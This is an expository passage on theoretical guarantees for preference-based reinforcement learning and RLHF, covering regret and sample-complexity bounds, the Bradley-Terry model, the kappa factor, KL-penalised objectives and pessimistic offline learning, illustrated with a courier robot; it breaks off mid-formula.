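# Theoretical guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning with multiple or changing objectives

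## What is being learned and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. In its standard form, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces that number with a person's judgment about which of two behaviours is better. This helps because designers often cannot write down a reward that captures what they want, and an agent that maximises a faulty reward may score highly while doing the wrong thing. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of driving and robotics, where users can have trouble both specifying a numerical reward and demonstrating the behaviour they want. The same idea, called reinforcement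 learning from human feedback, is now part of how language models are trained. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it is used mainly for style and for subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify.

Theorems in this field bound how much such an agent can lose while it learns, or how many judgments it needs before its behaviour is close to the best available. Each theorem rests on assumptions about the environment and the person who judges.

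### The task, and a courier robot

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the robot is at a crossing, the light is red), a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent works in episodes of H steps. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and its return is the total reward along it. Because chance can lead one policy to produce many different trajectories, a policy's value is its average return.

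Consider a courier robot with four policies and two objectives, speed and safety. For simplicity, assume every run of a given policy earns the same two returns, one for each objective. A person's objective weights are numbers for how much each objective matters to them, and a policy's score for that person is the weighted sum of its two returns.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Score, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Score, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Score, weights (0.2, 0.8) |
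|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Poor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Balanced is best for any speed weight between 3/8 and 5/8. Fast is best above that range, and careful is best below it. Poor is never best, because balanced scores higher on both objectives.

### One bit per pair of runs

The robot does not have access to this table. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) sets out the standard feedback protocol. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses two policies and runs both to get two trajectories. A person picks the better trajectory, and the agent receives that choice as a single bit, 1 if the first trajectory won and 0 if the second did. The agent then revises its estimates and chooses the next pair of policies.

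A comparison of two trajectories gives only one bit of information. If an episode has 200 steps, the label doesn't indicate which of the 200 choices decided the preference. (Novoseller and colleagues treat this as a credit assignment problem.) A person could instead compare two actions in the same state, or two states, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews methods of both kinds. But judging an action by its long-term effect requires knowing where it leads, which is difficult, and comparisons of trajectories are the most common type.

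To learn anything from the labels, the agent needs an assumption that ties them to something worth maximising. The usual one is that every trajectory has a hidden score s, and that the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their scores. The function that turns the difference into a probability is the link function. In the Bradley-Terry model it is the logistic function:

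P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Under the logistic link, a person choosing between two runs with equal scores picks each 50% of the time. They pick the higher-scoring run 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 99.3% when they differ by 5. So a person with equal weights, shown a balanced run that scores 7 and a fast run that scores 6, picks the balanced one 73% of the time. At large differences the curve is almost flat and the labels hardly vary, and this effect enters many regret bounds through a factor called kappa. Other links are possible, and Novoseller and colleagues prove their theorem for a linear one. Whether real people choose with logistic noise is an empirical question.

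Surprisingly, noise in the labels helps. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the labels are deterministic, a unique optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose a person always prefers trajectory A to B and B to C, without error. Whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A half the time and C half the time depends on how much better A is than B, and B than C, but error-free labels reveal only the order. With logistic noise, the person chooses the worse trajectory more often when the gap is small, so the labels also reveal the size of the gap.

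Even then, the labels identify only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score in the table leaves every probability the same. For language models, where a person compares two answers to the same prompt, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons fix the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. They therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. The shift doesn't affect the choice of the best answer to each prompt, since it changes the scores of all answers to that prompt equally. The unit of measurement is also a convention. If the logistic function has an unknown "temperature" that divides the score difference, doubling all scores and the temperature together leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

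Most theorems also assume linear utility, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of d known features of the trajectory and only the weights are unknown. Novoseller and colleagues use features that count how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair, so d is the number of such pairs. Pacchiano and colleagues allow any known features of the whole trajectory, including ones that are not sums over steps, such as whether the robot ever went back for a parcel it had dropped. The best policy may then have to depend on the entire history of the episode.

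Under linear utility, a comparison gives information only about the direction in which the two trajectories differ. Balanced and poor differ by (2, 2). If the weights sum to one, their scores always differ by 2, so even a thousand labels on that pair would leave the trade-off between speed and safety as uncertain as before. Fast and careful differ by (8, −8), so labels on that pair give direct information about the trade-off. The agent is judged on both trajectories it runs but learns only from the contrast between them. Novoseller and colleagues point out that this is one reason standard proofs for numerical rewards do not carry over.

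Comparing trajectories also differs from comparing policies. For example, a policy that scores 10 half the time and −8 otherwise averages 1 point more than a policy that always scores 0, yet it wins only about half of the comparisons between them. A learner that only counted wins would rate the two policies as equal. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this by estimating the weights from the features of the trajectories shown, then averaging the estimated score over each policy's trajectories.

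### Regret, and why the square root matters

Regret is the total shortfall of the policies played against a benchmark, here the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues average over the two policies of each round:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds of [ best score − (score of first policy + score of second policy) / 2 ]

With equal weights, a round in which the robot runs fast and poor has regret 7 − (6 + 5)/2 = 1.5. A round in which it runs balanced twice has zero regret but gives no information about the trade-off, so a low-regret agent must eventually stop experimenting.

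Conventions differ between papers, so bounds must be converted before they can be compared. Novoseller and colleagues add up the shortfalls of the two policies, which doubles the figure, and their T counts single time steps. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, define regret as the amount by which the best option's probability of beating a chosen option exceeds one half. Their "strong" regret includes both chosen options, while their "weak" regret counts only the better of the two. For the round with fast and poor, strong regret is 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61 and weak regret is 0.23.

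The most important feature of a regret bound is how it grows with T. Suppose a theorem guarantees regret of at most 50√T for the courier. The worst round, in which the agent runs poor twice, adds 2 to the regret, so no agent's regret can exceed 2T.

| Rounds T | Bound 50√T | Bound per round | Most that any agent can lose, 2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
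| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 2,000,000 |

Total regret may keep rising forever, but the average loss per round is at most 50/√T, which shrinks towards zero. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round need never fall. A robot that learns nothing and runs fast every time has regret of exactly T, so a linear bound is compatible with no learning. A bound of 2T holds for every agent by arithmetic. Below 625 rounds, as in the top row of the table, 50√T exceeds 2T, so the theorem is true but rules nothing out.

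### From regret to a number of samples

Sample complexity is the number N of comparisons that suffices for an error of at most epsilon with probability at least 1 − delta. It is the relevant measure for someone who wants one good policy at the end and does not mind losses along the way. Some theorems also count episodes or steps in the environment. Xu and colleagues bound steps and comparisons separately, which matters when the robot's time is easier to get than the person's.

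"With probability 1 − delta" refers to chance in the environment, in the labels and in the agent's own random choices. With delta = 0.05, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, the stated error bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions, and in the others the error could be any size. Delta does not cover the possibility that the person doesn't follow the assumed model, in which case the bound can fail every time.

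A regret bound can often be converted into a bound on sample complexity. Chen and colleagues do this by picking one of the policies played, uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is the regret divided by the number of rounds, and by Markov's inequality the actual shortfall exceeds the expected shortfall divided by delta with probability at most delta. Dividing by delta makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the courier's bound after 10,000 rounds, 0.5 per round, is a bound on expected regret. At delta = 0.1 it becomes a guarantee of 5, which is useless when the worst policy falls short by 2. After a million rounds the guarantee is 0.5. Bounds proved directly usually depend on delta only through log(1/delta), which rises from 3.0 to 6.9 as delta falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

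Chen and colleagues convert a bound for an agent with ordinary numerical rewards between 0 and 1 per step into a number of episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an allowed error of epsilon, about S·A·H³/epsilon² episodes suffice. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an allowed error of 1 out of a maximum return of 20, that is 3.2 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

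Bounds are usually stated in O(·) notation, which hides constant factors, or Õ(·), which also hides logarithmic factors. They describe how regret scales, but not how many rounds a method needs. For example, if regret is Õ(d√T), doubling the number of features d roughly doubles the regret and quadruples the rounds needed to reach the same loss per round. But reducing a loss of C/√T per round to 0.1 takes 100 rounds if C is 1 and 250,000 if C is 50, even though both regret bounds are O(√T). Anyone who needs an actual number has to look in the full theorem statement or its proof. Asymptotic results are weaker still, since they describe the limit as T goes to infinity and may not indicate how large T must be to get close to it.

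All of these are upper bounds, each for a particular algorithm. A lower bound shows that every algorithm must incur at least a certain loss in some environment. When the upper and lower bounds are close, improving the guarantee substantially requires stronger assumptions or richer feedback, not just a better algorithm.

Regret is a measure for online learning, in which the agent chooses what to run next and must balance exploration against using what it already knows. In offline learning, the comparisons already exist and the agent cannot ask for more. Sample complexity is then the natural measure, and what can be learned depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour of the policy to be learned. If nobody compared a careful run with anything, labels on other runs cannot establish how good it is, however many there are, unless an assumption such as linear utility links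 it to runs that people did compare. Lambert describes a basic recipe for language models in which developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them and then optimise against it. This recipe uses human labels offline. Online versions repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the current model's answers.

### Two meanings of "preference", and three ways to have more than one goal

The word "preference" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a comparison, such as a person's judgment that a balanced run was better than a fast one. In work on several objectives, it often means the objective weights, such as (0.5, 0.5). An algorithm "for unknown preferences" might therefore learn from comparison labels, or it might receive a numerical return on every objective and lack only the weights. These are different problems with different bounds, and the quickest way to tell which one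 a paper studies is to check what the agent observes in each round. The two meanings are related because comparisons are evidence about weights. If a person picks the balanced run over the fast one, a speed weight below 5/8 becomes more likely, though one label can't prove it when labels have logistic noise.

A goal can be multiple or changing in three ways. First, one person may have several objectives, like a customer who wants a delivery robot to arrive soon without knocking anyone over. Each policy then has m returns, and comparing policies requires either a set of weights or a measure that doesn't use weights, such as Pareto regret. Second, several people may each have a clear goal but disagree. For example, a dispatcher may give speed and safety weights of (0.8, 0.2), while the residents of the street give them (0.2, 0.8). Someone must then decide what goal to pursue for the whole group,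 and no amount of data can settle that. Third, one person may want different things at different times, such as speed until the robot has an accident and safety afterwards. Old labels are then misleading, and the benchmark has to change as the person's preferences do.

The labels alone may not reveal which case holds. When the choice is between fast and careful, one person with equal weights is indifferent and picks fast 50% of the time. The dispatcher picks fast 99% of the time and a resident 1% of the time, so a pool with equal numbers of labels from each also favors fast 50% of the time. A person who switched from the dispatcher's weights to the residents' halfway through would produce the same total. Other pairs help somewhat, because balanced beats fast in 73% of the indifferent person's labels and in 58% of the pooled ones. But a dataset that does not record who gave each label, and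 when, lacks the most direct evidence of which case holds.

### From dueling bandits to trajectories

The theory began with the dueling bandit, a problem without states. The learner has K options, called arms, and in each round picks two and observes only which one wins. Yue and colleagues introduced the K-armed version in 2009 with search engines in mind, since a user's clicks on a mixed list of results show which of two ranking methods did better but not how good either is. Their regret bound grows as K log T divided by the margin by which the best arm's probability of beating the runner-up exceeds one half. The bound assumes a consistent order among the arms and some regularity in the winning probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry model satisfies both assumptions. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, sort the many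 variants of the problem mainly by what they assume about the feedback. In the most general setting that *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes, an adversary may change the winning probabilities every round.

Guarantees for whole trajectories came a decade after the first bandit results. In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues proved what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It is asymptotic and averages over a prior distribution on environments. A year later, Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time analysis, for finding a policy within epsilon of the best. Pacchiano and colleagues then bounded regret over a finite number of rounds under the logistic model. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extended regret bounds to general function approximation, with a lower bound for the linear case. Its algorithm uses least squares to fit a preference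 function for pairs of trajectories. The regret bounds of Novoseller and colleagues and of Pacchiano and colleagues rest on the narrower assumption that a single hidden score explains every label and stays the same in every round.

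## Bounding regret when one fixed reward explains every comparison

If one fixed score explains every label, an agent can estimate that score from comparisons and rule out more policies as labels accumulate. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that such an agent's regret grows as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. In many later proofs, the agent similarly estimates the weights, finds which other weights fit the labels, and runs two policies that might both be best but whose difference is uncertain. The proofs then add up this uncertainty over all rounds.

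### From labels to a set of plausible weights

The score of a trajectory τ is φ(τ)·w*, where φ(τ) is a vector of d known features and w* is a vector of unknown weights. Known constants B and W bound the norms of φ(τ) and w*, respectively. A policy π has the feature vector φ(π), the average of φ(τ) over its trajectories, and its score is φ(π)·w*. In the simpler version of the theorem, the transition probabilities are also known, so the agent can compute φ(π) for any policy without running it.

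After each round the agent fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the labels seen so far most probable. Let x be the features of the first trajectory minus those of the second, and σ the logistic function. Each label adds log σ(x·w) to the quantity the agent maximises if it favours the first trajectory, or log(1 − σ(x·w)) if it favours the second. A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² keeps the estimate from growing without bound when the early labels all agree. If the estimate's norm still exceeds W, the agent projects it back into the allowed range.

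The agent then builds a matrix from the comparisons it has made:

V = κλI + sum of x xᵀ over past rounds

Here I is the identity matrix. The plausible weights w are those within 2κβ of the estimate ŵ, where distance is measured as √((w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ)) and β grows roughly as √(d log T). This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that many comparisons have covered and wide in the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true weights in every round.

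Suppose the courier robot has compared fast with careful 100 times, and κλ = 1. The uncertainty about a score gap is proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x). For fast against careful, this quantity has fallen from 11.3 to 0.1. For balanced against poor, it is still 2.8, because the comparisons gave no information about the direction in which those two policies differ.

### Two policies that might both be best

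The agent keeps a policy as a candidate if no other policy beats it by more than the uncertainty in their score gap. This is a form of optimism, the principle of treating an option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. The agent then runs the pair of candidates whose score gap is most uncertain. In the example, that pair would be balanced and poor if both were still candidates. Poor is worse on both objectives, but the theorem limits only the length of the weight vector and allows negative weights, so the agent has to learn from labels that poor has the lower score.

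This choice of pair controls regret. With high probability the best policy is also a candidate, so the score gap between it and either chosen policy is no more uncertain than the gap between the two chosen policies. A candidate also cannot fall short of the best policy by more than a fixed multiple of that uncertainty. Both chosen policies are therefore nearly optimal when the uncertainty between them is small. A round may add a lot of regret when that uncertainty is large, but its label is then informative.

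The last step is to add up the uncertainties. If every comparison lay in the same direction, the squared uncertainties would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and would sum to only 14.4 after a million rounds. With d directions, the sum is at most about 2d log T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves then sum to at most about √(2dT log T). Multiplying by the radius of the ellipsoid, which adds another factor of √d, gives a leading term of d√T.

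One complication is that the labels concern two particular trajectories, while regret depends on the averages of two policies. The agent therefore keeps a second matrix built from average features, and an extra term α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)) covers the mismatch. For δ at most 1/e and λ at least B/κ, the theorem for known transitions is:

Regret(T) ≤ (4κβ + 2α) · √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd)))

with β = √λ·W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + TB/(κλd))).

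### What the theorems give in numbers

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret of d√T means that it takes d²/epsilon² rounds to reach an average loss of epsilon per round. With 10 features and a target loss of 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds. The full bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 130 billion rounds, assuming B = W = 1 (so that scores lie between −1 and 1), δ = 0.05 and κ = 9.5 (its value for score differences of up to 2). Below about 170 million rounds, the bound exceeds 2 per round, which is the most any agent can lose. The theorem therefore establishes the rate at which regret grows, but it is no practical use for deciding how many rounds an experiment needs.

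Even these constants are slightly too small. The proof that the best policy stays a candidate needs a radius of 4κβ + α, but the printed algorithm uses 2κβ + α. Using the larger radius throughout changes the 4κβ in the bound to 8κβ.

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it estimates them from the states it visits and adds a bonus to policies that pass through rarely visited states. With S states and A actions, the second theorem bounds regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

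κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5 · S√(AdT)

with probability at least 1 − 15δ, so a 95% guarantee requires δ = 1/300. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10 features and κ = 9.5, the three terms are about 95√T, 25,000√T and 57,000√T. At this level of kappa, learning how the environment behaves accounts for nearly all of the bound, and learning what the person wants for very little.

Pacchiano and colleagues also define regret in terms of win probabilities. Each round's regret is the average of the best policy's chances of beating each of the two chosen policies, minus one half. When B and W are at most 1, this regret is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the score regret, so a guarantee for one implies a guarantee for the other. With larger scores, the two measures can differ much more. A policy that scores 10 points below the best has a score regret of 10 but a win-probability regret of just under 0.5,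 since no policy can win more than 100% of the time.

Their win probability also differs from the share of comparisons a policy would win, because they apply the logistic function to the difference between the two policies' average scores. By this definition, the policy from section 1 that scores 10 or −8 with equal chance has a 73% chance of beating the one that always scores 0, but it would actually win about half of the comparisons. A bound on this kind of regret therefore doesn't predict how often people will prefer the agent's runs.

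This analysis assumes that the score is linear in the known features. If it isn't, the ellipsoid can shrink around the wrong weights and the agent may permanently discard the best policy, after which regret grows in proportion to T. The algorithm does not detect this, because the policy that looks best under the current estimate always passes the candidate test. A separate check compares the model's predictions with the labels for pairs that the agent did not learn from. If the fitted model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time but A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the gap is about nine standard errors and the model is wrong for that pair.

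### The price of near-certain comparisons

Kappa is the largest inverse slope of the logistic function over all possible score differences. At a difference of x, the inverse slope is 2 + e^x + e^−x.

| Score difference | Chance that the better run wins | Inverse slope | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
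| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The last column refers to repeated labels on a single pair. When one run nearly always wins, the labels can show that it is better, but showing how much better takes a great many of them.

The leading term of both theorems is proportional to κ, so the number of rounds needed for a given average loss grows with κ². At κ = 150, this factor is about 22,600, which turns the 10,000 rounds above into roughly 226 million. That seems too pessimistic, because the labels needed to measure one score difference in the table grow in proportion to the inverse slope, not its square. Near-certain labels also vary less, which offsets part of the loss from the flat curve. Pacchiano and colleagues give a milder dependence on κ in a remark after the first theorem, and their abstract omits κ. But the theorem itself contains the term 4κ√log(1/δ), which no choice of λ removes,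 so anyone applying the result should use the linear factor.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, improve the dependence on κ by proving a bound whose leading term grows with √(κ + B²), where B again limits the length of the weight vector. For large κ, the number of rounds then grows in proportion to κ, in line with the table. But κ itself grows exponentially with the range of scores, so the bound still does too. If each of H steps can add at most 1 to the score, κ is 2 + e^H + e^−H, or about 485 million for an episode of 20 steps.

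Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid this, because the size of a score difference reflects how consistently the person chooses. Dividing all scores by 20 describes a person whose labels are much noisier. The agent also can't use the actual differences, because it doesn't know them in advance. For a person with equal weights, the largest gap among the courier's four policies is 2, and the inverse slope there is 9.5. But if the agent knows only that the weights are positive and sum to one, it must allow for a person who cares about speed alone. The gap between fast and careful is then 8, and kappa is about 2,980.

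Comparing runs of similar quality helps in practice because the curve is steep there. The bounds in these theorems don't reflect this benefit, since they use the smallest slope over all possible pairs.

### When the score is not linear

*Human-in-the-loop* keeps the same structure but replaces the linear score with any class of functions that give the probability of preferring one trajectory to another. The agent fits one of these functions to the past labels by least squares and also keeps all the others that predict those labels almost as well. It then runs the two candidate policies on which the kept functions disagree most.

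The bound depends on the eluder dimension of the class instead of the number of features. This is the length of the longest sequence of trajectory pairs in which, for each new pair, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but differ on the new one. For a linear class it is about d. For a logistic class it can be larger by a factor of the square of the ratio between the logistic function's steepest and flattest slopes. With score differences of up to 5, that ratio is 38 and its square is about 1,400. The regret bound contains the square root of the eluder dimension, so it is again linear in kappa, even though regret here is measured in win probabilities.

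If the transitions and the preference probabilities are both linear, with p and q features respectively, the regret is at most about p√(HT) + q√T. Any algorithm has regret of at least p√T + q√T in some environment, up to a constant. The transition term is larger in the upper bound by a factor of √H, or about 4.5 for 20 steps.

The lower bound comes from a seemingly easier problem, in which the agent sees a success or failure after each episode. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can solve this problem by using a simulated judge to compare pairs of runs. If one run succeeds and the other fails, the judge prefers the success; otherwise it tosses a coin. The chance of preferring the first run is then (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the runs' chances of success, which is a valid linear preference model. A known lower bound for success-or-failure feedback therefore also limits how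 well any algorithm can learn from comparisons. Because the construction uses linear probabilities, it does not show how much of the kappa factor is unavoidable under logistic noise.

### Making the computation feasible

The algorithms so far are useful mainly for proofs and are impractical to run. They maintain a set of candidate policies and search it for the most uncertain pair. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, deterministic policies, even counting only those that depend only on the current state. Wu and Sun point out that dynamic programming, the standard way to find a best policy without listing them all, does not apply to this search.

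Dueling Posterior Sampling (Novoseller et al.) uses random sampling to get around the problem, though its guarantee is only asymptotic. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and weights. To choose each of the two policies, it draws one sample from this distribution and runs the policy that would be best if the sample were true. The draws differ while the agent knows little, which makes it explore, and it explores less as the distribution narrows and the draws begin to agree.

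Wu and Sun use the idea to prove a finite-time, worst-case bound for environments whose transitions and rewards are linear in d known features of each state and action. In every round, their agent fits the weights by maximum likelihood and adds random noise that matches its uncertainty about whole trajectories. It then finds the best policy for the noisy weights by dynamic programming and compares it with the previous round's policy. With logistic labels and finitely many actions, every step runs in polynomial time.

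The agent also decides whether to ask the person to compare two trajectories. It draws pairs of plausible reward models and requests a label only if their average disagreement about the two trajectories exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces regret but requires more labels. In terms of T alone, regret of T^(1−b) requires about T^(2b) labels, for any b up to 1/2. Over a million rounds, for example, regret is of order 32,000 with a thousand labels and of order 1,000 with a million. A lower bound for dueling bandits shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off as T grows.

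Making the algorithm practical gives a much weaker bound in the other quantities. The leading term grows as d³H^2.5·√T, and a second term, independent of T, grows as d^8.5·H^5.5. With 10 features and 20 steps, the second term is about 4.5 × 10^15 before multiplying by its factor of (κ + B²)^1.5. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H can be loose. They also analyse a posterior sampling method for nonlinear models. Its bound is on regret averaged over a prior distribution and is again linear in κ.

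### Using an ordinary reinforcement learner

Another approach turns comparisons back into numerical rewards and passes them to an existing algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, do this with an interface that keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference trajectory. When the learner needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the plausible functions roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, the interface returns that number without asking the person for a comparison. If they don't, the person compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a score difference.

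If the learner tolerates small reward errors, it then needs exactly as many episodes as it would with real rewards. It needs about D²κ²/g² comparisons, where D measures the complexity of the reward functions and g is the reward error it tolerates. For a standard algorithm for problems with finitely many states and actions, g is about ε/H.

Whether this saves human effort depends on how simple the reward is. In the example from section 1 (100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an allowed error of 1), an ordinary learner needs about 3.2 million episodes. If a person compares single actions with rewards between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1. When the reward is linear in 10 features, the person makes about 1 million comparisons, again ignoring constants and logarithms. When every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, D is about 400 and the number of comparisons rises to 1.7 billion, 26 times the number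 of steps the agent takes. A version designed for comparisons reduces the dependence on D from cubic to linear in one class of problems, but the number of labels it needs also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

Wang and colleagues also show that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when there are only two possible links. For example, suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons, B beats C in 88%, and A beats C in 95%. Under the logistic link, A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above C. Another increasing link could produce the same percentages from gaps of 1 and 1.2. Relative to a policy that always produces B, one that produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time scores −0.2 under the first link and +0.12 under the second. More labels would not show which policy is better, because both links produce the same percentages.

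### Logarithmic regret with a penalty for change

For language models, developers usually don't maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

objective = average reward − (1/η) · KL(policy, reference)

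A small η means a heavy penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret against the best policy for this objective can grow as log T instead of √T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

The gain comes from the penalty, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the rewards. Without it, the best policy always picks the best response, and a small error in the estimated rewards can switch it to the wrong one. The best penalized policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(η·reward) and rescales. Suppose the reference picks two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and η = 1. The best policy then picks the better response 73% of the time. An agent that overestimates the reward gap by 0.2 loses 0.0037, and one that overestimates it by 0.1 loses 0.00095, about a quarter as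 much. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the squared error, which falls about as 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows about as log T.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any response is within a factor of e^η of the reference's, so the agent always has some chance of sampling a good response. The algorithm therefore needs no confidence set or optimism. In each round, it samples a response from the policy that is best for its current reward estimate and compares it with a response from the reference.

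Three features of the benchmark limit what this result means. First, regret counts only the learned policy, not the reference policy that supplies the other response. Pacchiano and colleagues average over both policies, so under their definition regret would grow in proportion to T whenever the reference is worse than the best policy.

Second, the constant is exponential in η. For general preferences, where the benchmark is a policy that does at least as well as any opponent it faces, Wu and colleagues bound regret by a constant times e^η · D · log(MT/δ). M is the number of candidate preference models, and D is a version of the eluder dimension, which can itself depend on T. The factor e^η is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. They prove bounds of the same order in T for the Bradley-Terry model.

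Finally, the best policy for the penalised objective may earn much less reward than the best response. Suppose the reference gives the best response a probability of 1 in 1,000 and every other response earns 0.2 less. That policy chooses the best response half the time only when η reaches about 35, which makes e^η about 10^15. The logarithmic bound is therefore of little use to someone who wants the highest reward, although it is strong for someone who wants to stay close to the reference.

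### Why one-step results do not carry over to trajectories

Wu and colleagues' result covers single-step problems, in which the agent receives a prompt and gives one response. A response made of many words still counts as one step, because the model can assign any probability to any complete response. A courier robot can't do this with its trajectories, because they depend partly on traffic and pedestrians, and it has to discover where its actions lead. The limit on probability ratios also weakens as trajectories get longer. If a policy can be up to e^η times as likely as the reference to take each action, a trajectory of 20 actions can be up to e^(20η) times as likely, which is about 485 million for η = 1. Runs of the reference policy may then almost never resemble those of the best policy.

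Judging whole trajectories can by itself make learning much harder. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct environments with only two steps and known transitions, where the reward at each step is a simple nonlinear function of d features. An agent that sees the reward at each step can find a near-optimal policy in about d²/epsilon² episodes, while one that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d. This is consistent with the bounds in *Human-in-the-loop*, because the eluder dimension of the total reward must also be exponential in d for these environments.

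They also give a positive result for comparisons of trajectories, provided that some mix of training situations could cover everything the candidate policies do and that the agent's function classes are rich enough to represent the rewards and the value of each action. If C measures how hard the environment is to cover and the function classes have about d parameters, the agent needs about C·d·H³/epsilon² pairs of trajectories, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This bound omits a constant that depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to reward, so near-certain comparisons still increase the number of pairs needed.

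The algorithm fits the reward and the action values jointly. Chen and colleagues show that, for agents that see total rewards, fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can fail. The agent may get stuck in a region where its own runs never produce the data needed to correct the reward model, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough.

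## Bounding error when the comparisons were collected beforehand

An agent that learns from a fixed set of comparisons cannot correct its reward model where the dataset has gaps. At best, it can be guaranteed to do about as well as the policies that the data cover. The usual way to get this guarantee is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest score that is plausible given the data.

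### How a good fit can produce a bad policy

Suppose the courier's score has a third feature, the number of red lights the robot runs. The person gives speed and safety weights of 0.5 each and gives red lights run a weight of −6. The dataset holds 1,000 comparisons, half between fast and careful runs and half between balanced and fast runs, and the robot stopped at every red light in every run. A new policy, reckless, has speed 14 and safety 2 and runs one red light per trip, so its true score is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 = 2.

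The two runs in each comparison never differ in red lights, so the red-light weight has no effect on the likelihood of the labels, and a penalty on large weights sets it to zero. Even if the other two weights are exactly right, the fitted reward gives reckless 8 and balanced 7, so an agent that maximises it chooses reckless and loses 5 points. More labels of the same kind would not fix the problem, and testing on held-out comparisons from the same dataset would not expose it, since those contain no red lights either.

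Chance can cause similar problems where there is little data. Suppose the dataset also includes 20 unusual routes, each with its own feature and a score 2 points below the balanced route's, and the person compared each with the balanced route only once. Each unusual route has a 12% chance of winning its comparison, so there is a 92% chance that at least one wins. Maximum likelihood then raises the winner's score as far as the limits on the weights allow, and the agent picks that route.

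Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use an example with four actions to prove that maximising the fitted reward can lose at least 0.1 on average for every sample size N above 1, while a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as 1/√N. They connect this failure to experiments in which the true reward rose and then fell as developers kept training a policy against a fitted reward.

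### Choosing the best worst case

The pessimistic agent fits weights ŵ and builds an ellipsoid of plausible weights, as the online agent does. It then scores each policy at its lowest value in the ellipsoid and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Under linear utility this value has a simple form:

pessimistic score of π = (φ(π) − v)·ŵ − r·c(π)

c(π) = √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v))

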